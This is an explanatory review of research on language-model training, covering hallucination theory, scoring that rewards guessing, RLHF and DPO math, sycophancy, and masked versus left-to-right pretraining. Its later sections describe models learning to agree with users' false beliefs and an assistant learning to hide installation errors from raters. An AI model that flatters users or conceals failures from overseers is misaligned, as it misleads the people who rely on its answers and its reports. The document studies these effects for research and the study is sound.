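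Adding more "I don't know" to the training text would not be enough to prevent these errors. Suppose 10 per cent of the passages about people's birthdays say that the date is unknown. For a person who does not appear in its training text, a calibrated base model will output "unknown" about 10 per cent of the time and a date the other 90 per cent. These rates reflect how often writers lacked the information, which has little to do with whether the model lacks it.

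### How well the assumptions fit real text

The birthday theorem assumes that training examples are independent draws from one source. Developers often delete duplicate passages, which breaks this assumption. If they removed every repetition, each fact would appear once and the singleton rate would be 100 per cent, even though the training data would contain the same facts as before. The number of facts that appear once in a deduplicated collection therefore can't be used to determine a real model's error rate.

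The theorem also assumes that users' questions come from the same source as the training examples. Kalai and colleagues admit that this is unrealistic and say that one may expect even more errors when the assumption fails. Whether errors increase depends on what users ask. People who mostly ask about celebrities, for example, will see fewer invented birthdays than the theorem suggests.

Real facts also come in many wordings, while the theorem allows only one per fact. Kalai and Vempala's earlier version of the result, published in 2024, counts all paraphrases as one statement. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) notes that the strength of that version's calibration condition depends on how finely one groups the statements. Language models assign probabilities to particular wordings, so anyone testing the condition on a real model has to choose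 a grouping first.

Relaxing the assumption that facts have no pattern, which looks the least realistic, changes the result less than one might expect. *Innovation* (2026), a paper on when models must hallucinate, describes two forms of this assumption in the 2024 version. In the strict form, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true given the training data. In the looser form, the probabilities may differ from the average by up to a fixed factor. Suppose a clue narrows each birthday to a month of 31 days. Guessing evenly among those dates is wrong 97 per cent of the time, so a calibrated model with a singleton rate of 20 per cent would still make errors about 19 per cent of the time. The guaranteed minimum error rate for 100 million examples would drop from 18 to about 12 per cent, mostly because the formula becomes looser when there are fewer wrong answers.

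### Experiments with one-off facts

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the 2025 paper, Vempala called the work "entirely theoretical". In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) used the 2024 version to guide what they describe as the first experiments on the relationship.

The researchers started with bigram models, which predict each item from only the one before it. Every training example listed an actor, a co-star, a film, and the film's director, genre and year. They controlled how often facts repeated, trained each model on 10,000 examples and had it generate 10,000 more. As the share of facts that appeared only once in training rose from 0 to 100 per cent, the share of false outputs rose from about 0 to about 50 per cent.

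The results go in the direction the theory predicts. An error rate of 50 per cent when every fact is a one-off doesn't contradict the bound, because the models also became less calibrated as one-off facts became more common. Miao and Kearns did not strictly check the inequality. Some of the errors probably have another cause too. A bigram model that has just produced a director's name has no record of which film it named before, so it can easily attach the wrong genre. The trigram model confuses "her mind" and "his mind" because of the same weakness.

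The researchers then fine-tuned four small pretrained models on invented biographies. Two were versions of T5, which Google had pretrained to predict hidden stretches of text, and two were versions of GPT-2, a next-token model. All four learned the biographies through next-token prediction, and they made fewer errors when fewer of the biographies appeared only once.

Miao and Kearns also deliberately made the models overconfident by repeating a small part of the training data. When they repeated 5 per cent of the examples ten times in the last third of training, the smaller T5 model's rate of false statements fell by roughly 40 per cent. Its accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, whereas ordinary training would have continued to improve it slightly. With GPT-2, late repetition increased false statements, while repetition at the start of training reduced them by 8 to 10 per cent.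 The theorem doesn't predict this difference between the models. Miao and Kearns suggest that it comes from whether a model can use text on both sides of a word. But T5 and GPT-2 also differ in design and pretraining data, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of masked prediction.

The check used small models and artificial facts, and it was not fully independent. The published paper lists its reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of the Georgia Institute of Technology, whose initials and affiliations match those of Kalai and Vempala.

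### Other arguments that errors are inevitable

Repeating some facts reduces errors partly by making a model return to what it has learned well, and Miao and Kearns warn that it may bring up those facts too often. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) and Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2025) study a similar trade-off. According to Kalai and colleagues, these works show that for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid outputs or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. For example, a model that only stated Einstein's birthday would avoid errors but leave out nearly every other valid output. This argument doesn't rest on calibration, but the summary gives no error rate to compare with the 18 per cent for birthdays.

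Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) make the more sweeping claim that no language model can agree with a computable "ground truth" on every possible input, as Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) give a short proof along the same lines in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*. They list all the models in some class that a computer could enumerate, and all possible questions. They then define the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's answer, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong about at least one question.

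The proof is valid, but it constructs the true answers so that every model gets at least one wrong. It doesn't show that any model must be wrong about Canberra, or that anyone would ever ask the question a given model gets wrong. It also counts "I don't know" as wrong whenever the constructed answer is something else, whereas Kalai and colleagues count it as valid. Mohsin and colleagues also claim that each model must fail on infinitely many questions. Their printed proof has an indexing mistake and again yields only one failure per model, but listing every model infinitely often would repair it.

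They also give an argument about a real problem, deciding whether a given computer program will ever stop running. If a model made only finitely many mistakes on this problem, a programmer could add a table of corrections and have a program that always answered correctly. Turing proved in 1936 that no such program can exist, so the model must make infinitely many mistakes. The argument assumes that the model has to answer yes or no every time. A model that may say "I can't tell" can avoid false answers by abstaining on the hard cases.

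Both proofs by Mohsin and colleagues apply however the developers trained the model, whether on masked words, next tokens or human ratings. So unlike the theorem by Kalai and colleagues, they can't explain why prediction leads to wrong birthdays more often than wrong capitals.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Developers use post-training partly to reduce fluent errors, and it could in principle teach a model to abstain when it lacks a fact. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models discourages abstaining. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for anything else. A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being correct has an expected score of 0.1, while "I don't know" scores zero. Any guess that might be correct therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining.

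"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews ten influential benchmarks and finds that nine grade answers as simply right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may earn 3 or 4 points while a fair answer containing made-up facts earns 5 or 6. Benchmark scores are separate from both prediction and human ratings, but they influence which data, training methods and finished models developers choose.

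The proposed remedy is to state a confidence target t in each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If the model's chance of being right is q, its expected score for answering is

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when q is above t. A target of 0.5 makes the penalty 1, a target of 0.75 makes it 3, and a target of 0.9 makes it 9. (The preprint prints 2 for the target of 0.75, but the formula gives 3, as does the later journal version.) Take the model that gave Sydney a probability of 0.5 and Canberra 0.4. Under ordinary grading its best move is to say Sydney, for an expected 0.5 points. With a target of 0.75, saying Sydney has an expected score of −1, so the model does better by abstaining.

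Earlier researchers had also proposed penalties for wrong answers, but usually without telling the model what the penalty was. When the penalty is unstated, whether a cautious model scores better than a bold one depends on the scoring system. If the question states the penalty, the same model can guess when the penalty is low and abstain when it is high.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the journal version of the paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues tested a simple way to reduce errors on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using 4,326 short factual questions. The model answers each question twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. Under ordinary grading, this reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated the scoring, the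 method did better than the plain model for all four models at every penalty. With no penalty, where abstaining makes no sense, they had the model pick the better of its two answers instead.

The researchers did not train any models on the new scoring, so the experiment shows which method the scoring favours but not whether developers who adopted it would produce more truthful models. Telling the models how they would be scored was not enough to make them cautious. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four plain models scored below zero and would have done better by never answering. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that more than a quarter of the answers a model gave were wrong.

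## What training on ratings does, in theory

A model that predicted text perfectly would repeat a common misconception as often as writers do. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) points out that developers may want a model to know about a misconception that half of people believe, but not to assert it in half of its answers. Training on ratings can change how often the model asserts the misconception, and in an idealised version of RLHF, the change follows a short formula.

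### From rewards to probabilities

RLHF looks for a model that earns a high average reward without moving too far from where it started. Formally, it maximises

average reward − (1/β) × divergence from the starting model

The divergence is again the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and β is the optimisation pressure. A larger β means a smaller penalty for moving away from the starting model. The starting model, which theorists often call the base, has usually already been trained on demonstrations.

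Write base(y) for the probability that the starting model gives to an answer y, p(y) for the trained model's probability, and r(y) for the reward. The objective is then

Σ p(y) × [r(y) − (1/β) ln(p(y)/base(y))]

Since r(y) equals (1/β) ln e^(βr(y)), the two terms in the bracket combine:

−(1/β) Σ p(y) ln[p(y) / (base(y) × e^(βr(y)))]

This looks like a divergence, except that the quantities base(y) × e^(βr(y)) don't add up to 1. Call their sum Z. Dividing by Z gives a proper set of probabilities:

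ideal(y) = base(y) × e^(βr(y)) / Z

The objective is now (1/β) ln Z minus (1/β) times the divergence between the trained model and this ideal. Training can't change Z, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two match, so the ideal is the best possible result. It gives each answer its base probability times e to the power β times its reward, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

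*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) notes that the same proof justifies a standard method of approximate Bayesian statistics. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the starting model as a prior belief about what to write, and the reward as evidence that updates it. They also show that without the divergence term, the best model would put all its probability on the single highest-scoring answer, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. If someone asked it for a poem, it would write the same poem every time.

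The formula concerns the probabilities of whole texts, so it applies to next-token models and masked diffusion models but not to encoders such as BERT.

Training on ratings therefore reweights the answers the base model can already produce. If two answers have the same reward, their relative odds don't change. Suppose a base model has no information about a stranger's birthday, and it outputs "unknown" 10 per cent of the time and otherwise one of 365 dates at random. A reward model that can't identify the right date will score all the dates equally, so training can't make the right one more likely than the others. It can only change how often the model gives a date at all. If raters' preferences give "unknown" one extra unit of reward, its share rises from 10 to 23 per cent at β = 1. If dates get the extra unit instead, its share falls to 4 per cent.

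An answer with a probability of zero stays at zero. In principle, enough reward can make a one-in-a-million answer common, but RLHF scores only the answers the model writes during training, and the model would hardly ever write that one.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, aims at the same optimum without training a separate reward model. It uses the formula in reverse. If a model is ideal for some reward, that reward must be

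r(y) = (1/β) ln(p(y)/base(y)) + (1/β) ln Z

Z is a sum over every possible answer, which makes it very expensive to estimate. But the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so Z cancels, and the chance that a rater prefers A to B is the logistic function of

(1/β) × [ln(p(A)/base(A)) − ln(p(B)/base(B))]

Developers can then adjust the language model directly until this expression predicts the raters' choices, using the same cross-entropy loss that trains a reward model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that this method makes training simpler and more stable. The method needs the probability of each whole answer, but the usual masked diffusion loss gives only a bound on that probability.

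Rafailov and colleagues define β as the reciprocal of the pressure used here, so their default setting of 0.1 corresponds to a pressure of 10. If raters prefer A to B 73 per cent of the time, which means a reward gap of 1, the ideal model at that setting multiplies the odds of A against B by e^10, or about 22,000. A fairly mild preference among raters would become a near-certainty in the model, although a training run that stops early won't get that far.

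### How agreement with a false belief grows

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of truth or sound judgment. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia use the reweighting formula to work out when training on ratings increases sycophancy.

Suppose a user says that Sydney is the capital of Australia. The starting model agrees 30 per cent of the time and corrects the user 70 per cent of the time, and agreement earns one unit more reward than correction. At β = 1, the share of agreeing answers becomes

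0.3e / (0.3e + 0.7) ≈ 0.54

At β = 2, e² replaces e, and the share reaches 76 per cent. The outcome depends heavily on where the model starts:

| Agreement before training | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 54% | 76% | 98% | 99.99% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 6.9% | 60% | 99.6% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 13% | 96% |

Training at β = 1 or 2 barely changes a model that is nearly certain of the truth. The table shows that this holds only under moderate pressure, although Shapira and colleagues say that certainty effectively eliminates the effect. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by the same factor whatever the starting odds, and a large enough factor overcomes any starting odds above zero. The model also has to be certain after reading the user's claim. A model that answers "Canberra" to a neutral question may be less certain when the user has just said Sydney.

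Real answers vary in reward even when they all agree with the user. Shapira and colleagues prove a general rule that allows for this:

change in how often a behaviour occurs = covariance(behaviour, e^(βr)) / Z

The covariance is over the starting model's answers. It is positive when answers that show the behaviour tend to have a larger weight e^(βr) than the rest, and in that case training makes the behaviour more common. The rule holds for any behaviour, including hedging or giving long answers. For one that is either present or absent, with a starting share of s, it becomes

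change = s(1 − s) × (average weight with the behaviour − average weight without it) / Z

In the example, if correction has a reward of zero, this is 0.3 × 0.7 × (2.72 − 1) / 1.52, or 0.24, the rise from 30 to 54 per cent.

When the pressure is weak, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the change in agreement is roughly β × s(1 − s) times the difference in average reward. Agreement then increases if agreeing answers receive a higher reward on average. Under strong pressure, a few very high rewards can matter more than the average. Suppose that corrections always get a reward of 1, nine out of ten agreeing answers get 0, and the tenth gets 5. Corrections have the higher average reward, and at β = 0.1 agreement falls from 30 to 29 per cent. At β = 1 it rises to 71 per cent, because e^(βr) gives so much weight to the rare answers with a reward of 5.

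### From raters' choices to a reward gap

The reward gap comes from the raters' choices. Shapira and colleagues show that if those choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula and the reward model learns them perfectly, the gap in average reward equals the raters' average log-odds of choosing agreement. The average is taken over pairs with one agreeing and one correcting answer. If raters pick agreement 73 per cent of the time in every such pair, the log-odds are ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. At β = 1, a reward gap of 1 raises agreement from 30 to 54 per cent, so the model's behaviour can be calculated from the raters' choices.

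Agreement can win most comparisons and still earn less reward on average. If nine out of ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60 per cent of the time and the tenth wins only 1 per cent of the time, raters choose agreement in 54 per cent of comparisons. But agreement's average log-odds of winning are −0.09, because the tenth answer's heavy losses outweigh the other nine's narrow wins. The fitted rewards can also favour correction when raters lean towards agreement if the raters' choices don't fit the Bradley-Terry formula. Shapira and colleagues construct such a case with four answers, and prove that it can't happen when the lean is large enough compared with the reward model's errors.

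Raters may favour answers that agree with a mistaken belief in the prompt because agreement seems supportive, or because they share the belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if shared beliefs matter much, training will produce more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, but they do not test this.

### Testing the prediction

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using trivia and common-misconception questions from an existing sycophancy test. In some prompts the user suggests an answer, as in "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". In others the user challenges the model's first reply and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to put accuracy first. Three openly available reward models then scored all 128. One was descended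 from BERT and had about 0.4 billion parameters, and the other two, with 3 and 7 billion, came from families of next-token models.

Corrective answers had the higher average score on most prompts, but agreeing answers had the higher average on roughly 30 to 40 per cent. That share was similar for all three reward models, and slightly higher when the user challenged the first reply.

The researchers next tested whether these gaps predict how sycophancy changes under best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and the software keeps the one with the highest reward. If every agreeing answer outscored every correction, a model that agreed 30 per cent of the time would agree 51 per cent of the time with two answers to choose from and 76 per cent with four. In the experiment, sycophancy rose with N on prompts where agreeing answers had received higher rewards and fell on the others.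 The same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the answers, so a pattern like this was likely. The result is still useful because gaps measured on answers written to order carried over to answers that a different model gave without those instructions.

They also compared an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model before and after reinforcement learning and found the later version more sycophantic. The comparison covers only one pair of models, both of which predict the next token.

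The 30 to 40 per cent figure is less certain than it looks. The instructions may have changed the tone of the answers as well as their content, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that reward models may have scored the agreeing answers higher for their encouraging style. They did not control for length or sentiment. In one of their sample prompts, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, and a model that agreed would not clearly be endorsing a false belief.

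### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. They calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement:

penalty = (1/β) × ln(average weight of agreeing answers / average weight of correcting answers)

If this is negative, no penalty is needed. In the Sydney example it is exactly 1, which cancels the reward gap and leaves agreement at 30 per cent. The penalised model is the closest, of all models that agree no more often than the starting model, to the one ordinary RLHF would have produced. For instance, it keeps the relative odds that RLHF gave different corrections, so it still benefits from the raters' other preferences.

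The penalty doesn't remove the 30 per cent of agreement that was there before. It also requires software that can detect agreement and identify which users are wrong, since penalising agreement with a user who correctly says Canberra would make the model worse. Implicit agreement is hard to detect, and a model under training pressure may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. Setting a separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so the researchers suggest using the same penalty for all prompts with false beliefs. They did not test their version, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

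### When raters see only part of what happened

The rater who doesn't know Australia's capital judges an answer without knowing whether it is true. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study a more general form of this problem in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their model, raters see only part of what a system did, form a belief about the rest, and prefer the behaviour they expect to be better. With unlimited comparisons, the learned reward measures how good the system's behaviour looks to the rater.

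In one of their examples, an assistant installs software and the rater sees only a log. The assistant can add a command that hides error messages. If the installation doesn't appear in the log, the assistant either skipped it or tried, failed and hid the error. Suppose that installation works half the time, and that success is worth 6, a visible failure −5, a hidden failure −6 and skipping the installation 0. The rater thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that such a log results from a hidden failure, and so values the log at −0.6.

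| What the assistant does | How it looks to the rater | What it is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs and hides errors | 2.7 | 0 |
| Skips the installation | −0.6 | 0 |

Training on these ratings favours hiding errors. With these values, showing errors would get a higher rating only if the rater thought the chance of a hidden failure was above 83 per cent.

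Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation: the system looks better to raters than the truly best behaviour would, and raters overestimate it more than they would that behaviour. The definition doesn't require any intention to deceive. Suspicious raters can cause the opposite problem, overjustification, in which a system gives up real value to avoid being underestimated. For example, if raters doubt that a silent installation worked, an assistant may learn to produce long, unwanted logs. According to the main theorem, if no behaviour is both truly best and rated best, the learned behaviour must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. Lang and colleagues argue that this result extends to DPO, which learns from the same comparisons.

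The theorem assumes a single rater whose beliefs stay fixed during training. A perfectly rational rater who knew exactly how the system behaved would give correct feedback even without seeing anything. The theorem also leaves out the divergence term. If that term were included, the reweighting formula would apply to the reward as the rater perceives it, and a model that almost never hid errors at the start would start hiding them only under strong pressure.

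Lang and colleagues checked their examples in small simulations with an artificial rater. The behaviour changed at the predicted thresholds in the error-hiding example and, with four exceptions, in the long-log example. When they built the rater's beliefs into the learning method, it found the best behaviour in three of the four test cases where ordinary RLHF had failed. In the fourth, the comparisons didn't contain enough information to identify the true reward. Nobody has a comparable description of what real raters believe.

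### When raters differ in ways the model can't see

A reward model usually receives a prompt and an answer but nothing about the person who rated it. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) examines what the reward model learns when raters differ, using the example of a college-admissions assistant whose users rate whether it should mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80 per cent of users are well off and lose 1 unit of value from the mention, while the other 20 per cent gain 20 units. Mentioning the grant is worth 3.2 units on average, but it loses 80 per cent of comparisons, so its reward is 1.4 lower than that of leaving it out. If the starting model mentioned the grant half the time, the trained model would mention it 20 per cent of the time at β = 1 and 6 per cent at β = 2.

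A comparison records which answer someone prefers but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover each answer's average value from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. Ordinary training does rank answers by average value if the differences between raters act like random noise that is equally large for every answer. The Pell Grant example does not meet this condition, because the grant matters far more to one group than the other.

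With more than two answers, the reward model ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average share of wins against the others. This ranking follows from fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to comparisons in which every pair appears equally often, so developers don't have to choose the rule themselves.

The rule can give the highest reward to an answer other than the one most raters prefer. Suppose 60 per cent of raters rank three answers A, B, C, and 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60 per cent of the time, for a score of 0.6. B beats A 40 per cent of the time and C every time, for an average of 0.7, so B gets the highest reward. If C were left out of the comparisons, A would win. The majority could also make A win by falsely claiming to rank C above B, which would lower B's score to 0.4.

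Siththaranjan and colleagues looked for such effects in a public dataset from Anthropic. Raters chose the more helpful answer in half of its comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer above a safe one 52 per cent of the time, the one trained on harmlessness 4 per cent, and the combined one 25 per cent. The harmlessness model was no better than chance at recognising helpful answers.

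They then trained reward models to predict a range of possible scores for each answer and judged answers by the low end of that range. This penalises answers on which the two kinds of rater would disagree, without requiring a record of which kind gave which rating. The better version preferred the harmful answer 13 per cent of the time. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66 per cent, compared with 68 per cent for the ordinary combined model.

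### Exact formulas and actual training

These theorems assume unlimited comparisons and, where they concern the final model, exact optimisation. Korbak and colleagues distinguish between aiming at the wrong target and failing to reach the target. Partial observation and hidden differences among raters produce a wrong target, so more data of the same kind wouldn't correct it. Limited data and imperfect training add further errors.

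In a real dataset, most pairs of answers appear once, with one winner. For such a pair alone, the loss keeps falling as the reward gap grows, so no finite gap minimises it. The reward model has to generalise from similar pairs, and the theory doesn't describe how well it does. The formula also omits parts of real training procedures, such as the ordinary text prediction that OpenAI mixed into InstructGPT's last stage.

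β is not a dependable dial in practice either. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit penalty for divergence often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a set distance. A model that stops early may not lie on the path of ideal models that the formula describes.

Strong pressure creates a further problem because, as Rafailov and colleagues note, the reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those it learned from. The formula uses every score as if it were correct. If the one agreeing answer in ten received its reward of 5 by mistake, agreement would still rise to 71 per cent.

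## Controlled comparisons of masked and left-to-right training

Masked and next-token prediction have the same lowest possible loss given unlimited text and capacity, but a model may still learn more from one than the other when the amount of text is fixed. The direct way to test this is to train two models of the same design on the same text and change only the prediction task. Researchers have done this for both encoders and models that generate text.

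### Encoders trained both ways

Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, trained 38 models with 210 million, 610 million or 1 billion parameters. The basic comparison uses fifteen of them. At each size, they trained one model left to right and four by masked prediction, with 20, 30, 40 or 50 per cent of the tokens hidden. All fifteen were trained on the same 100 billion tokens of English web text in the same order.

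The researchers then fine-tuned the models on twelve datasets, trying six learning rates and five random seeds for each, for a total of over 15,000 runs. The datasets cover four kinds of task. Sentence classification includes judging whether a film review is positive and whether one sentence follows from another. In token labelling, the model picks out names of people, places and organisations. In question answering, it marks the answer in a passage, and in retrieval it finds passages relevant to a query.

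These are the average scores out of 100, with the masked model's score first in each pair. The masked models were trained with 40 per cent of tokens hidden.

| Task | 210 million | 610 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification | 84.9 / 82.8 | 87.0 / 83.6 | 88.2 / 82.7 |
| Token labelling | 92.1 / 92.2 | 92.2 / 92.7 | 92.5 / 92.5 |
| Question answering | 49.4 / 39.3 | 62.8 / 42.1 | 70.3 / 44.5 |
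| Retrieval | 75.8 / 72.8 | 79.6 / 76.2 | 80.0 / 78.7 |

One dataset, ReCoRD, accounts for much of the gap in question answering. Each of its questions is a sentence with a blank that the model must fill with a name from the passage, a task that resembles masked training. At 610 million parameters, the masked model scored 39.9 on ReCoRD and the left-to-right model scored 0.4. Without ReCoRD, the gap falls from 21 points to 11, which is still large. On SQuAD-v2, the left-to-right model scored 56.4. A model that always replied "no answer" would have scored about 50, because about half of the questions have no answer.

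The classification gap also depends on the dataset. At 1 billion parameters, the two models were almost equal at judging film reviews (92.9 and 92.5), but the masked model was far better at deciding whether one sentence follows from another (84.4 against 71.9). Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues suggest that labelling names depends less on the wider context than the other tasks do, which would explain why the left-to-right models did so well at it. However, their lead at 610 million parameters depends on the masking rate. The masked model trained with 20 per cent of tokens hidden scored slightly higher than the left-to-right model (92.8 against 92.7).

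During fine-tuning, every model could use the text on both sides of each word. The left-to-right models had not been trained to do this, and they had at most 1,000 steps to adapt. This may explain some of the gap. Adding 12,000 steps of masked training before fine-tuning raised the 610-million-parameter left-to-right model's question-answering score from 42 to 63.

### The faster start of left-to-right training

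The left-to-right models were ahead early in training. After 2,000 of the 42,000 steps, the 610-million-parameter left-to-right model scored 47.8 on retrieval and the masked one scored 30.6. The masked model caught up on classification and question answering by about step 10,000 and on retrieval by step 20,000, but it never caught up on token labelling.

A simple count of predictions may explain most of this early lead. Because it predicts only 40 per cent of the tokens, the masked model needs 5,000 steps to make as many predictions as the left-to-right model makes in 2,000. The scores at those two points are close for three of the four tasks:

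| Task | Masked, 5,000 steps | Left-to-right, 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification | 72.5 | 73.6 |
| Token labelling | 89.4 | 89.5 |
| Question answering | 27.9 | 26.9 |
| Retrieval | 54.5 | 47.8 |

Early in training, each masked prediction improves an encoder about as much as a next-token prediction does, and improves it more for retrieval. But the masked model has to process 2.5 times as much text to make the same number of predictions. The comparison is rough because the question-answering scores varied a lot between runs and the learning rate was still rising during the first 2,000 steps.

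### Left-to-right training followed by masked training

Left-to-right training starts faster, but masked prediction usually finishes with higher scores, so Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues combined them. They trained a 610-million-parameter model left to right for roughly the first quarter of 42,000 steps, then on masked prediction for the rest. Compared with masked prediction for all 42,000 steps, this raised scores from 62.8 to 67.8 on question answering, from 92.2 to 93.1 on token labelling, and from 87.0 to 87.9 on classification, while retrieval scores barely changed.

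The same split also did better on almost every task in shorter runs of 12,000 and 22,000 steps. Other splits were less reliable. An even split over 42,000 steps scored 59.5 on question answering, below masked prediction alone, although its results varied widely between fine-tuning runs.

All of these runs hid 40 per cent of the tokens in the masked stage. With 20 per cent hidden, masked prediction alone scored 65.0 on question answering, which reduces the combined method's lead from 5 points to 3. A different masking rate might have improved the combined method too, but the researchers did not test this for the quarter split.

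They also compared ways of extending a finished model. They gave the two 610-million-parameter models that had already processed 100 billion tokens another 22,000 steps of masked training. The model that had started with left-to-right training scored higher on classification (88.4 against 87.5) and token labelling, about the same on retrieval, and a point lower on question answering. For someone who needs an encoder and already has a good left-to-right model, converting it looks like a sensible choice.

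Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *Seq vs Seq*, found less benefit from switching. Their Ettin models come in matched pairs from 17 million to 1 billion parameters and were trained on about 2 trillion tokens, 20 times as many as the models above. At all six sizes, the masked model scores higher than its left-to-right partner on two of the measures they report and lower on a third. With 400 million parameters, the masked model scores 42.2 against 39.9 and 91.3 against 88.2 on the first two measures, and 48.2 against 53.1 on the third.

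They then trained each model further on the other task. At 400 million parameters, extra masked training raised the left-to-right model from 39.9 to 41.4 on the first measure but lowered it from 88.2 to 87.6 on the second. Extra left-to-right training raised the masked model from 48.2 to 49.1 on the third measure, far short of the 53.1 that the left-to-right model reached. The two studies may differ because of the length of the first stage. A model trained on one task for 2 trillion tokens may need a much longer second stage before it changes substantially.

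### A masked model that writes

LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter masked diffusion model, generates its own text, whereas encoders are judged on text that someone else wrote. Nie and colleagues report that LLaDA did better than left-to-right models they had built for comparison, and that it was competitive with Meta's LLaMA 3 8B, a next-token model of the same size. According to the survey *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (2025), the comparison with LLaMA 3 covered 15 standard tasks.

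The comparison between LLaDA and LLaMA 3 is not controlled, because different teams trained the two models on different text. LLaDA's results still show that a masked model can learn from examples in the prompt and follow instructions about as well as a good next-token model. Before LLaDA, one could suspect that these abilities required left-to-right training.

LLaDA also did better than OpenAI's GPT-4o at completing poems backwards, which means supplying an earlier line from a later one. Left-to-right models are bad at this kind of task, a weakness known as the reversal curse. A model that has often processed "A is B" may fail to produce A when given B. The likely reason is that next-token training always has the model predict a later line from an earlier one, whereas masked diffusion training hides each line about equally often and so also trains the model to predict the earlier line from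 the later one. The test exposes this difference well, but few users need to recite poems backwards, so it is weak evidence of which model is better overall.

### Training on scarce and repeated text

Predicting text in every possible order slows learning when text is plentiful, but it can help when developers have to train on the same text many times. In a ten-token sentence, next-token prediction gives the model the same ten problems on every pass. With masked prediction, the model may have to predict any of the ten tokens from any of the 512 subsets of the other nine, which makes 5,120 different problems. These overlap a great deal, but a model can't solve all of them by memorising the sentence from left to right.

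Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, trained 100 masked diffusion models and 100 left-to-right models, varying the amount of unique text, the model size and the number of passes over the text. When unique text was scarce, the masked diffusion models reached a lower loss on new text and did better on other tasks. They attribute the advantage to training on a variety of token orders. Masked diffusion losses are normally upper bounds on the true loss, so the comparison may understate how much better these models were.

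In *Dual-Objective Language Models*, Samuel and Charpentier (2025) looked for the best mixture of next-token prediction and masked diffusion. They trained 50 models with 470 million parameters, each on 32 billion tokens, including repeats. The most extreme setting repeated the same 250 million tokens 128 times. Each training step ran on 256 processors, and they set the mixture by assigning some processors to one task and the rest to the other. Both tasks adjusted the same parameters.

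With 128 repetitions of the text, the model trained only left to right improved quickly and then got much worse, because it was memorising the text. The masked diffusion model learned slowly but kept improving. A mixed model learned quickly and did not get much worse later. Up to 16 repetitions did the left-to-right models no obvious harm, but overfitting became a problem at around 32.

Samuel and Charpentier say that combining next-token and masked training was best in every setting they tested. That is generous for models that only write left to right and have enough text, because replacing a sixteenth of their next-token training with masked diffusion made a negligible difference. The gain was clearer in tests where the model could use text on both sides. Models with between 1/256 and 1/16 masked training did much better on these than models with only masked training, even when text was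 plentiful. A share of 1/256 is about 125 million of the 32 billion tokens. It seems that a model can learn most of what it needs to fill blanks from next-token prediction, and needs only a little masked training to use it.

Kosmopoulou, Georgiou and colleagues (2025), in *Masked Diffusion Language Models with Frequency-Informed Training*, trained a masked diffusion model for ten passes over a much smaller collection of 100 million words. They describe the results as competitive with a baseline that mixed masked and next-token prediction. They did not train a purely left-to-right model for comparison, so their work gives only weak evidence about which task is better.

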